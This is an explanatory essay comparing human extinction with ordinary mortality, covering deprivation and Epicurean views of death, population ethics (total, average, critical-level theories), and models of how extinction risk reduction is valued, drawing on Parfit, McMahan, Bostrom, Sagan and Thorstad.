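# Human Extinction Compared with Ordinary Death in Moral Theory and Risk Decisions

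## What is being compared: everyone dying at once and everyone dying in turn

Human extinction is the death or dying out of all human beings, with no successors who count as human. In ordinary mortality, age, disease, accident and violence kill people one by one while humanity continues. Everyone now alive will die in one of these two ways. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about what would make extinction bad, and economists and decision theorists have more recently asked how much risk of it people should accept. Both groups have to settle whether the certainty of ordinary death makes extinction matter less morally, or changes which risks of extinction are worth taking.

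Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that a catastrophe that killed everyone would obviously be horrific, but that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The deaths alone therefore cannot be all that sets extinction apart. Mogensen suggests that the key difference seems to be that, if humanity survives, the dead will be "survived by others", which leaves the question of how much that is worth.

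### Three meanings of "we all die anyway"

People who answer worries about extinction with "we all die anyway" can mean at least three things, and the consequences are quite different.

They may be talking about the size of the loss. Everyone alive has a limited number of years left, so extinction tomorrow would take only those years from them. A woman of 85 would lose a few years, and a child of five perhaps seventy. The arithmetic behind this limited-loss reading is correct for living people, but a limited loss can still be very large, and it leaves out anyone not yet alive.

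Or they may be talking about a choice. If doing nothing is itself fatal, a gamble that might kill everyone could still be worth taking, provided it might also save people from the deaths they now face. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this deadly-baseline reading to artificial intelligence far beyond human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had argued in a book that if anyone builds such a system, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a slowly rising daily risk of death. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success brings many healthy years.

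The argument depends on the prospect of a cure. An asteroid offers none, so the deadliness of ordinary life is no reason to tolerate the risk of a strike. The patient also differs from humanity in an important way, because other people live on if the operation fails. Bostrom sets that difference aside by counting only the interests of people who already exist.

On the remaining view, the survivors reading, everyone dies in both outcomes, and what matters is whether anyone comes after them. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, compares humanity to a forest. All its trees will die, and it lasts only if new ones replace them. Human births currently exceed deaths, and Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 132 million births and 63 million deaths for 2025. Much of the philosophical dispute about extinction is over whether humanity matters over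 and above the individual people in it.

Someone can accept one of these readings and reject another. A person might grant that extinction takes only about forty years of life from the average victim and still refuse Bostrom's kind of gamble, because she thinks the absence of later generations outweighs any number of years gained. Someone who cares only about the living might take the gamble and consider the forest irrelevant.

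### What the living would lose

The deprivation account, the most widely accepted view of why death is bad for the person who dies, holds that a death is bad to the extent that it takes away good life the person would otherwise have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have prospered for 25 years and then suffered for five. The badness of her death for her is the total welfare in the life she would have had minus the total welfare in the life she did have. If she had instead faced 25 wretched years followed by five tolerable ones, her death would have been good for her. Epicurus argued, by contrast, that death is nothing to us, because good and bad lie in sensation and the dead have none. If he was right, a painless extinction would harm none of the people it killed.

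How bad a death seems depends largely on what we assume would otherwise have happened. Mogensen borrows a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a bus kills a young person who absent-mindedly steps off the curb. If we imagine only that the crash was not immediately fatal, she would have lingered for a few weeks with terrible injuries, and her death that day hardly looks tragic. McMahan's remedy is to imagine that there was no bus, while keeping as much as possible of her life up to that day. Mogensen recommends the same for extinction, so that we compare a catastrophe with a history without that threat, rather than one in which the same threat kills everyone a little later. Some causes are hard to remove in this way. For an extinction caused by climate change, a history in which the planet never warmed is too far from the real one to be a sensible comparison. Even when the cause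 is easy to remove, as with an asteroid, the people it would have killed still age and die eventually, which limits how much they lose.

*All countries*, a table of United Nations projections published by the French demographic institute INED, gives a world population of 8.3 billion in 2026 and 7.7 deaths a year per thousand people. That works out at 64 million deaths a year, or 175,000 a day. Ritchie and Mathieu's figure for 2025 is slightly lower, and Bostrom uses a similar figure of 170,000 a day. At the current pace, it would take about 130 years for as many people to die as are alive today.

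To estimate how many years each person has left, Bostrom subtracts the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, roughly 73, and rounds the result to 40. Multiplying by 8.3 billion people gives about 330 billion life-years (one life-year is one year of life for one person). This method is crude because people who have reached 30 have survived childhood and can expect to live past 73. In *The coming acceleration of global population ageing*, Lutz, Sanderson and Scherbov used a better method, weighting the remaining life expectancy at each age by the share of the population at that age. In 2008 they forecast an average of 42.8 remaining years in 2020 and 42.1 in 2030. With those averages, today's total would be around 350 billion life-years, which is too close to Bostrom's figure to change any of the arguments.

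At present death rates, immediate extinction would deprive living people of at most about 330 billion expected life-years in total. A 1% chance of it therefore reduces their combined life expectancy by 3.3 billion years, or just under five months each. These figures don't account for how good those years would be, and they assume that death rates stay roughly the same. If researchers learned to slow ageing, the same people would have far more to lose from extinction, and also far more to gain from whatever made that advance possible.

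Two things vary independently in all this: how many years the living lose, and whether anyone follows them.

| What happens | Life-years lost by people now alive | Does anyone come after them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mortality continues | None (this is the baseline) | Yes |
| Everyone freely stops having children | None, if the last generation lives as long as it would have anyway | No |
| A catastrophe kills nine people in ten at random and the rest rebuild | About 300 billion | Yes |
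| A catastrophe kills everyone | About 330 billion | No |

The right-hand column doesn't settle who counts as coming after. Biologists declare a species extinct when its last member dies, but Finneron-Burns doubts that this captures what people care about in the human case. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population, and also a virus that permanently destroys everyone's ability to reason. In both cases the species survives, but most of what people value about humanity is lost. Mogensen imagines a future in which no human organisms remain, but billions of minds run on computers, copied long ago from human brains, with psychologies and virtual bodies much like ours. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. Both philosophers think that where to draw the line depends on what one values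 in humanity, and the phrase "successors who count as human" leaves this open. The question matters less for extinction in the near future, because a catastrophe next year would end the species and everything else people mean by "humanity" at the same time.

### What counts as a loss when nobody suffers it

Universal childlessness is the difficult case in the table. In a small version, a hundred people live good lives and nobody comes after them. In the alternative, the same hundred live equally good lives and have a hundred children, who also live good lives. Is the first outcome worse? It is worse for nobody in it, and the hundred children never exist, so they are not deprived of anything.

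On an impersonal view, the childless outcome can still be worse, because an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone who ever exists in it. The best-known impersonal view is the total view, on which an outcome is better the greater the sum of welfare over all lives ever lived. In *Population axiology*, a survey of theories for ranking outcomes with different populations, Greaves writes this sum as the number of people times their average welfare, with zero marking the point at which a life becomes worth living. If every life in the example has a welfare of 50, the childless outcome totals 5,000 and the other 10,000. But an impersonal view that ranks outcomes by average welfare counts the two as equally good, because the average is 50 in both.

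Person-affecting views rank outcomes by their effects on people who exist, or who will exist regardless of the choice. Greaves surveys several such theories, including presentism, which counts only people alive now, and necessitarianism, which counts everyone who will exist whichever option the chooser takes. Suppose a waste dump will poison someone in 2090 who is not yet alive but will be born whatever anyone does about the dump. That person's illness matters to the necessitarian but not to the presentist. In the case of the last hundred people, neither objects on behalf of the children who are never born.

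Such views rest on an intuition of neutrality, the claim that adding a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse in itself. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The words "in itself" allow for side effects, such as the parents' joy. Mogensen shows that "neither better nor worse" cannot mean "exactly as good". In Mogensen's example, Afryea has a life at welfare level 5, and Beom-seok could be added at either level 5 or level 6. If each addition left the world exactly as good as before, the two enlarged worlds would be equally good, even though the second is better for Beom-seok and the same for Afryea. A defender of neutrality therefore has to hold that the worlds with and without Beom-seok are not precisely comparable.

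### Where people disagree

The philosopher Émile P. Torres classifies positions on extinction by distinguishing the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, which is roughly the difference between dying and being dead. Nearly everyone accepts that going extinct would be bad at least to the extent that it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Torres calls this the consensus view, and three families of positions build on it.

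Equivalence views add nothing to the consensus. They hold that extinction can be bad only because of what happens to people as it comes about. Killing everyone would then be the worst catastrophe only because it would have the most victims, and it would not be bad if a last generation freely chose to have no children. Torres leans towards this position. Holders of further-loss views think that being extinct is also bad, perhaps because happy lives never happen, work in science and the arts is left unfinished, or the only beings known to act for moral reasons disappear. For them the childless ending is bad too, and many would say it is nearly as bad as the violent one. Pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct would be better than carrying on, because of human suffering or because of what people do to animals and the natural world. Most of them still condemn killing people to bring extinction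 about.

These families do not correspond exactly to the theories of value. A presentist will usually hold an equivalence view. Someone who accepts the total view will hold a further-loss view only if they expect future lives to be good on balance; if they expect misery, they should welcome an end to births. This is one reason Mogensen treats the value of humanity's future as an open question. "We all die anyway" also means different things on different views. On an equivalence view, the limited-loss reading covers a large part of what is at stake, though pain and fear add to the harm of the lost years. Someone with a further-loss view can accept the 330 billion life-years as a fair count and still think it leaves out most of the damage.

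Demographers can supply that count, but they can't determine from a life table whether it is a loss to anyone, or a loss at all, if a generation is never born. Philosophers address that question with arguments, which they test against judgments about invented cases. Decision theorists study a separate question, whether a risk that strikes everyone together is worse than the same expected number of deaths striking people separately. Life expectancy calculations and cost-benefit studies depend on earlier choices about whose welfare to count and how heavily to discount the future, and their results can vary widely with those choices. Psychologists can find out by experiment how bad ordinary people think extinction would be and what reasons they give. Their findings are evidence about the intuitions philosophers rely on, but much weaker evidence about whether those intuitions are right.

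## Whether certain death later makes extinction now less bad

Written out in full, the thought that mortality makes extinction matter less becomes an argument with six steps:

1. Everyone now alive will die, whether or not humanity goes extinct.
2. An event harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
3. People who were going to die anyway are no worse off for dying in an extinction.
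4. So extinction would harm nobody now alive.
5. Extinction is bad only if it harms someone, and nothing can harm people who are never born.
6. So extinction would not be bad.

The mistake is in step 3. The victim would otherwise have died a different death at a later date, and loses the years in between. The certainty of death supports only the limited-loss reading, on which those years limit how much each victim can lose.

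Step 3 as it stands would also excuse any killing, since the victim was going to die anyway. Murder could be wrong for other reasons, such as violating the victim's rights and terrifying the neighbours, but the same problem arises with deaths that violate no one's rights. If step 3 were true, a lightning bolt that killed a six-year-old girl would do her no harm, and a doctor who cured her leukaemia would do her no good, because the cure only postpones her death.

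The argument is right that extinction would not raise the number of deaths among people now alive. But the same is true of every war and epidemic in history, so years of life lost are a better measure than the number of deaths of how bad these events were for the people living at the time. Step 5 is a separate claim about the value of future lives, and a person can reject it whatever they think of the rest of the argument.

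### If death harms nobody

Epicurus's view that death is nothing to us also leads to step 4, but without relying on the first step. If death cannot harm the person who dies, then killing someone who would otherwise have lived for ever does not harm them either, so the certainty of dying later is irrelevant.

The Epicurean argument depends on the principle that a misfortune can befall a person only if that person exists when it occurs. In *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan calls this the Existence Requirement and tests it on the case of a man on holiday on a remote island. On Friday the man's life's work collapses back home, but the news can't reach him until Monday, and on Sunday a shark kills him. Many people would say that he suffered a misfortune on Friday even though he never learned of it. If the collapse had come just after his death, the Existence Requirement would imply that it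 was no misfortune for him, yet it is hard to believe that the timing makes all the difference. McMahan thinks the principle wrongly generalises from ordinary harms such as toothache, which do need a living sufferer, to death, the one harm that consists in no longer existing.

An Epicurean can still reply that a man is not harmed by what he never feels, so the case does not refute the Epicurean view. McMahan would instead give up the principle that implies death is not bad, because he is far more certain that death is bad than he is of the principle.

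He also offers the Epicurean a fallback, which is that continuing to live can be good for someone even if death is not bad for them. Killing would then be wrong because it prevents something good. This preserves the ordinary condemnation of murder, but it also makes a death bad in the same way as it is bad when someone who would have had a good life never comes to exist. An Epicurean who accepts this has to count those people as well as the living, and extinction then looks worse than it did on the deprivation account.

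The standard reply to Epicurus is the deprivation account, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in a strong form. Nagel did not think that inevitability makes death less bad. He wrote that death, however certain, is "an abrupt cancellation of indefinitely extensive possible goods". McMahan accepts the general idea but objects to the word "indefinitely". If everyone who dies loses an unlimited future, the loss is infinite at both thirty and eighty, and we can't explain why the earlier death is usually worse. He measures the loss by what would actually have happened if the person had not died then, which for human beings is living a while longer and dying of something else.

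McMahan's view still accommodates Nagel's thought. Ageing, disease and physical frailty together deprive everyone of a longer future, which he is willing to call a great misfortune. Someone who dies at the biological limit of human life has suffered this misfortune too, but we grieve less for him because he has had a fair share of life. On this view, an early death is a further misfortune on top of mortality itself.

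### What to compare a death with

The argument now depends on what "would otherwise have been" means in step 2. In McMahan's bus case, the death seems trivial compared with spending a few weeks dying from the injuries, but tragic compared with a life in which the bus never hit the pedestrian. In his 2002 book *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan calls the difficulty of picking the right alternative the Metaphysical Problem. He gives the further example of a man who dies of cancer at twenty, with a haemorrhage as the immediate cause. Without the haemorrhage, he would have lived a few more days, in pain and barely conscious, but without the cancer he would have had a long life. McMahan thinks it makes sense for the man's family to feel both relief and terrible grief, because each feeling fits a different comparison.

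In most cases, though, people settle on one alternative without thinking about it. McMahan identifies four criteria that seem to guide them. The alternative should remove the cause of death, preserve the victim's past, give the victim the best future that was open to them, and be loosely realistic, which rules out aliens rescuing the pedestrian. These criteria can conflict. When someone dies of a disease that has disabled them for decades, we keep their past fixed and imagine them living on disabled, rather than imagining that they never fell ill.

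McMahan acknowledges that he set out to describe how people evaluate deaths and that he found no solution that reason requires. He calls the way we settle conflicts among the criteria "more a matter of psychology than of rationality". A sceptic can use other comparisons, but would then have to accept that the pedestrian's death was trivial.

Even if we imagine the cause of death removed, a further difficulty remains when a second cause would soon have killed the person anyway. McMahan's 1988 article gives two such cases. In the first, the same bus kills Joe, who is 29, and Schmoe, who has just turned 30. The autopsy reveals that Joe had a silent disease that would have killed him within two months. If a bystander could have saved only one of them, it should have been Schmoe, who had more to lose. In the second, a soldier named Ivan shoots a cavalry officer during the charge of the Light Brigade.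 If Ivan had missed, another soldier, Boris, would have killed the officer seconds later, but nobody would say that the officer lost only a few seconds of life.

McMahan explains the difference by asking where the second threat came from. Both bullets belong to one chain of causes, which runs back to the battle and the war, so imagining that chain away removes Boris as well as Ivan. Joe's disease had nothing to do with the bus, so it remains when we imagine the accident away. Even so, Joe's mother would take no comfort from the autopsy. McMahan answers that her son's misfortune was real, and that it lay in the bus and the disease together taking away his future.

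### The slightly later extinction

Mogensen sets out the same puzzle for the species. Suppose humanity dies out on a certain date. In the most similar histories where it survives that date, the same cause wipes it out a little later, probably after much more suffering. Surviving that date would therefore have been little better, and perhaps worse. Because this reasoning works for any date, it would follow that extinction can never be a great tragedy.

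McMahan's remedy, which Mogensen applies to extinction, answers the puzzle. If we imagine away a whole nuclear war, there is no second round of missiles to kill the survivors of the first, just as we imagine away Boris along with Ivan. This comparison also excludes histories in which the threat kills almost everyone and leaves civilisation permanently ruined. Extinction therefore counts as worse than it would if the alternative were a few thousand survivors.

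The remedy is suited to judging how bad an extinction would be, but deciding whether to prevent one requires a different comparison. McMahan's doctors can avert the young man's haemorrhage but can't remove his cancer, so in deciding whether to act they are right to consider only what his next few days would be like. Similarly, a government that deflects an asteroid leaves every other danger in place. The benefit depends on the remaining hazard rate, the chance per year that something else causes extinction if nothing has done so yet.

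By a rough calculation, a person who would live for exactly 40 more years if humanity survived can expect about 33 of those years when the remaining extinction hazard is 1% a year. At 10% a year, they can expect about 10. The fact that something else would have caused extinction anyway is therefore a serious consideration only if that other cause is both likely and soon to occur. Joe's disease mattered because it would have killed him within two months.

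### Humanity will end anyway

If one cause does not drive humanity extinct, another eventually will. Handfield points out in *A good exit* that the Sun will become a red giant in around five billion years, that the Earth will be too hot for life long before then, and that even descendants who reached other stars would eventually run out of usable energy. The alternative to extinction now is therefore always a later extinction. He takes from the deprivation account the condition that a way of living and dying can harm a person or a species only if some reasonably similar alternative would have been better. If humanity had already had the best future open to it, its end would not deprive it of anything.

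Extinction next year would easily meet this condition if some of the futures it ruled out were good. But the condition changes the question, so Clifton asks in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction* why anyone should postpone extinction. Postponement is also the most that anyone can achieve with a single person's death.

When we imagine away the causes of a young man's death, however, it seems natural to stop once he has reached a normal old age, and humanity has no normal old age. *On becoming extinct* (Lenman 2002) builds on this difference to argue that, from an impersonal standpoint, it does not matter when humanity disappears. Today will turn out to have been the childhood of the species if people survive for countless millennia, or its old age if they vanish tomorrow. In a passage that Handfield quotes, Lenman concludes that the tragedy of dying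 young "has no obvious analogue in the career of our species". Some generation has to be the last and see its hopes for posterity come to nothing, and Lenman sees no obvious impersonal reason to prefer that it be a later one.

Handfield agrees that lasting longer has no value in itself for a species. He imagines two histories that contain equally many lives of equal quality. In one, a population the size of New York's lasts for a short time, and in the other, a population the size of Swindon's lasts for much longer. He sees no reason to prefer either. The example isolates the most plausible part of Lenman's position, that the date of extinction alone doesn't matter. But an earlier extinction would almost always mean fewer lives, and the example can't show that this is unimportant because it holds the number of lives fixed.

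The claim that history has no shape can also be disputed. *Unfinished Business*, an article that develops a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, defends the idea that early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business undone. If this is right, humanity can end too soon even without a natural lifespan.

Handfield thinks Lenman has missed an asymmetry in the misfortune of the last generation. Postponing extinction would benefit the people who were about to be last. It would not make those who become the last generation instead worse off, because they would not have existed otherwise. The interests of existing people therefore favour carrying on in every possible history. This is a good reply as long as the added lives are worth living. Handfield himself argues that they eventually won't be, as the planet or the universe becomes uninhabitable, and that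 it would then be better, impartially, for humanity to stop sooner. The timing of extinction would then matter, but in the opposite direction from the one most people have in mind.

### Dying together

A sudden extinction does one less harm per victim than ordinary death does, because it leaves no one to mourn. An ordinary death deprives the victim of their remaining years and also causes grief to those who loved them. The bereavements that victims would have gone through later in life don't reduce the harm further, because the deprivation account already subtracts them when it measures how good the lost years would have been. The reduction also depends on speed, since most people would watch others die first in a famine or pandemic that took a year to kill everyone.

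Dying last also does not seem especially bad in itself. In *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, Da Silva (2015) notes the intuition that the last person's death is not the worst in human history. The last person leaves no mourners or successors, but she loses much the same as anyone else who dies at her age. For Da Silva, extinction is bad because of any harm to the living and the good that is never realised, and neither depends on the final death being worse than others.

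The lack of anyone to carry on is more serious. People who reject the Existence Requirement, as McMahan does, will find it hard to deny that events after a death can be bad for the person who died, unless they also think that only experiences matter. The man on the island would then be worse off if his life's work collapsed the day after the shark killed him. In an extinction, everyone whose work, family or cause needed successors would be in his position. Lenman compares people's dismay at the prospect to that of a couple who had planned on children and learn that they can't have any. He grants that this dismay gives the living a good reason to care about extinction, though not an impersonal one.

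Handfield expresses a generation's wellbeing as *w* = *p* + *s*(*n*). Here *p* is the private goods the generation produces and enjoys itself, and *s* is the shared goods it gets when later generations continue what it began. The shared goods depend on *n*, the number of generations there will ever be. Extinction cuts them off for everyone at once, while ordinary mortality leaves them intact. Shared goods can also be negative, for instance if descendants wreck what their ancestors built.

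Their size is disputed. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, quotes the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, who thought that death could claim victory only when the last of the offspring perished. Trisel thinks this sort of concern is greatly exaggerated, because most people's goals, such as graduating, marrying, travelling or writing a book, need no later generations, and someone who wants readers in a thousand years has chosen an unrealistic goal. That seems right about fame, but less so about modest hopes, such as a parent's hope that a small child will grow up, or a researcher's hope that somebody will finish the vaccine.

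Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, extend the complaint to people who are already dead. They argue that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong the forebears who gave up life, limb or livelihood for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. The argument will persuade only those who think we can wrong the dead.

If shared goods count at all, each victim's loss is no longer capped by the years they had left to live. A woman of 85 might lose three or four years of life in an extinction, but she might also lose the future of her grandchildren and of a school she spent forty years building. Her age doesn't reduce that second loss.

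## Arguments that extinction is worse because it prevents future lives

The losses described so far fall on people who are alive now or who lived in the past. Many philosophers think extinction is bad mostly because it would prevent future lives. Everyone alive now will die anyway, but that does not reduce this loss, because the lives in question belong to people not yet born. Those people would eventually die too, but on the total view a life that ends after eighty good years still adds the value of all eighty years.

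### Parfit's three outcomes

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. The 99% war is worse than peace, and killing everyone is worse still. Parfit asks which difference is greater. He expects most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believes that the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone is "very much greater".

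A war that killed 99% of today's 8.3 billion people would cause about 8.2 billion deaths, and a war that killed everyone would cause 83 million more. In deaths, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit considers the second difference greater because survivors of the first war could continue civilisation, while extinction would end it. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation lasted that long and its whole history were compressed into a day, the part so far would take less than half a second.

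This assumes that the survivors would recover. If they died out within a few generations, or never rebuilt anything like civilisation, most of the future would already be lost once 99% of people had died, and the deaths of the remaining 1% would add much less to the loss.

Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the enormous reduction in the possible sum of happiness. He notes that Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought destroying humanity would be far worse than any other conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. For them extinction would be terrible because the highest achievements are still to come. Parfit's example was ethics without religion, which he thought many people had studied systematically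 only since about 1960. A person can therefore accept his comparison without accepting the total view. But for someone in this group, the loss depends on how much better the best future work would be than what already exists, and does not grow in proportion to the number of people.

Parfit had no complete theory to support his judgment. He thought the total view led to what he called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. He wanted a theory that avoided this, but admitted that he had not found one. Parfit (2017) still held that the absence of future people would probably be very much worse, given what they could achieve over the next million or billion years. Mogensen points out that Parfit was also tentative in 2011, when he asked whether human history would turn out to be worth it and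 wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good.

### Counting the people who would never live

A year before Parfit's book, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1983) put numbers on the same idea in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*. He objected that some commentators had left out everyone who would never be born when they argued that a war that killed everyone would be only about ten times as bad as one that killed several hundred million. He assumed a constant population, lives of about a hundred years, and ten million more years for humanity, roughly how long a successful species lasts. That gives 500 trillion future people and makes extinction about a million times worse than the smaller war. Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco later estimated a cumulative population of about a quadrillion (a million billion). They divided this by a billion direct deaths from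 a nuclear war and again got a factor of a million.

At the current rate of 132 million births a year, ten million years would bring 1.3 quadrillion births. The ten-million-year figure is doubtful, because how long other species have lasted is weak evidence of how long one that can build nuclear weapons will last.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) extended the count beyond the Earth. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them prevents more than ten trillion lives. If the inhabitants were minds running on computers, the estimate rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

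Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians should concentrate on reducing existential risk rather than on developing technology as fast as possible. By existential risk he meant the risk that intelligent life originating on Earth is destroyed or permanently loses most of its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing people do now is likely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. If a settled future would last a billion years, raising its probability by one percentage point is worth 1% of that time, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of ten million years in exchange. The argument also works with broader views of welfare, provided that value adds up across people and later lives count as much as earlier ones. Bostrom thought it would still hold if both conditions were loosened somewhat.

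Bostrom also considered utilitarians with a person-affecting view, who in practice count mostly people already alive. Sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people living in 2003. He judged that loss similar in scale to those from world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not automatically take priority over everything else.

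He then complicated this answer by noting that technology might halt ageing within a few decades. He thought any reasonable estimate of the chance that some people now alive will live to see space settled was at least about 1%. If much longer lives and greater mental powers would go on adding to people's wellbeing without sharply diminishing returns, even a small chance of them makes survival enormously valuable to the living. Speed also becomes valuable, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives get nothing from it. When speed and safety conflict, the total utilitarian should always choose safety, but someone who counts only the living has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone against the risk of dying of old age while waiting. Bostrom's 2026 comparison of humanity to a heart patient develops the argument for those who count only the living. For them,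 ordinary deaths are a major reason against delay, though the same deaths barely affect the total utilitarian's calculation.

### When lives do not simply add up

In Sagan's and Bostrom's comparisons, every extra good life adds its full value to the world. Other impersonal views don't count extra lives this way. The earlier example of the last hundred people, each with a lifetime welfare of 50, shows how much this difference can change the verdict on extinction. Suppose now that the hundred descendants they could have would each have a welfare of only 40, and that humanity would end after them anyway.

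Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount, *c*, from each person's welfare before adding up the total. A new life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above *c*, and worsens it if its welfare is below *c*. Variable-value theories multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so extra people matter a lot in a small population and very little in a large one. The table uses *N*/(*N* + 100) as that function, where *N* is the number of people who ever live.

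| View | No descendants | A hundred descendants | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,000 | 9,000 | Descendants |
| Critical level, *c* = 10 | 4,000 | 7,000 | Descendants |
| Critical level, *c* = 45 | 500 | 0 | No descendants |
| Average | 50 | 45 | No descendants |
| Variable value | 25 | 30 | Descendants |
| Variable value, after 10,000 earlier lives at 50 | 49.51 | 49.42 | No descendants |
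| Average, after 10,000 earlier lives at −10 | −9.41 | −8.92 | Descendants |

Philosophers adopt a positive critical level mainly to avoid the repugnant conclusion. With *c* at 10, a population of lives at welfare 1 has negative value however large it is. If future lives are well above this level, extinction is still an immense loss, because a quadrillion descendants who each add 30 would add 30 quadrillion. But if future lives fall below it, a long future is an equally immense disaster, even if everyone in it has a life worth living. Mogensen gives the example of an economy, predicted by the economist Robin Hanson, in which employers run copies of human minds for minutes or hours to do a single task and then stop them. On the total view, each copy adds a little value if its brief existence is pleasant, but on a critical-level view, such a short life would almost certainly fall below *c*,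 and billions of them would make the future a catastrophe.

On the average view, the loss from extinction is no longer astronomical. If the average life so far is at 50, a quadrillion descendants with lives at 60 would raise the average to almost 60, but a few trillion would raise it nearly as much. Extinction is therefore bad only if future people would be better off than the average person so far, and Parfit's billion years matter only as time in which lives might improve.

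That average has to include everyone who ever lives, so the verdict depends on people and animals whose lives nobody can now change. Mogensen reports a result by Christian Tarsney and Teru Thomas that when this fixed background population is large, average and variable-value theories behave approximately like critical-level theories, with *c* equal to the background average. The variable-value verdict in the table therefore changes once there are 10,000 earlier lives at 50, because new people at 40 are then below the effective critical level.

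If animals count, the background average may well be negative, because most animals that have ever lived were wild, and many died young of hunger, disease or predation. With 10,000 earlier lives at −10, having the descendants is better on the average view. It would be better even if their welfare were −5, because the average would rise from −9.41 to −9.36. Most philosophers who work on these theories find it extremely implausible that miserable lives could improve the world merely because others were more miserable. An average theorist can thus reach Parfit's conclusion that humanity should continue, but for a reason Parfit would have rejected.

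Animals also complicate the total view, because human activity displaces wildlife. Mogensen cites an average fall of 28% in the numbers of land vertebrates over about forty years. Suppose the hundred descendants in the example displaced 5,000 wild animals with a welfare of 1 each. The total would then be 1,000 higher without the descendants. If those animals would have had bad lives, displacing them would raise the total instead.

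One way to avoid the first result is to record each life's welfare as two numbers, one for higher goods such as friendship and understanding and one for simpler pleasures. Higher goods determine how outcomes rank, and simpler pleasures only break ties. No number of animals with slight pleasures could then outweigh a hundred good human lives. This also avoids the repugnant conclusion, but it implies that the smallest amount of a higher good outweighs any amount of simpler pleasures.

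### How later risks limit the gain

Even on the total view, Sagan's count assumes that if humanity avoids extinction now, it will survive for millions of years more. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on that assumption. In the simplest of his models, which he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

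*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4*v*. At 0.1%, it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose someone removes this century's risk completely but cannot affect later centuries. Humanity then gets this century's *v* for certain, followed by a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, just as before. The total is *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*, which is *v* more than the original value, whatever *r* is.

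This is because a higher risk gives people more to remove but also means that the future they save will probably be shorter, and these two effects cancel out. When the risk is 20%, removing it eliminates a one-in-five chance of losing 5*v*. When the risk is 1%, removing it eliminates a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 100*v*. Each is worth *v*, the value of one century. Reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the danger is greater. A one-point reduction is worth half of *v* when the risk is 2%, but only a twentieth of *v* when it is 20%.

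These results can also be expressed in life-years, the unit used for the living. If the population stays at 8.3 billion, a century contains 830 billion life-years. With a constant risk of 20% per century, the expected loss from immediate extinction would be 4*v*, or about 3.3 trillion life-years, roughly ten times the 330 billion that the living would lose. If ten million more years were guaranteed, the loss would be about 250,000 times what the living would lose. Humanity could expect ten million years under a constant risk only if that risk were about one in 100,000 per century, whereas Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six.

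Thorstad considers several ways that reducing extinction risk could still have vast value. Later centuries might be worth more than this one because more people would live better lives. When *r* is 20%, a 10% cut in this century's risk, to 18%, is worth 0.5*v* if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, and 4.5*v* if it grows with the square of that number. Action today might also reduce the risk in every future century, but even a 90% reduction in all of them, from 20% to 2%, would gain only 45*v*.

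A rapid and lasting fall in risk would restore the figures. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after Sagan's suggestion that a civilisation is in most danger between acquiring great technological power and learning to control it. Suppose the risk stays at 20% for two centuries, including this one, and then drops permanently to 0.1%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is now worth 16*v*. If the later risk drops to 0.01%, the cut is worth 160*v*. But if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1%, the same cut is worth only 0.4*v*, because humanity probably won't reach safety. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily chance of dying over a weekend with one who faces it every day for a year. The first person has good reason to spend heavily on survival. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever happens on the first day,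 and might do better to enjoy the time left.

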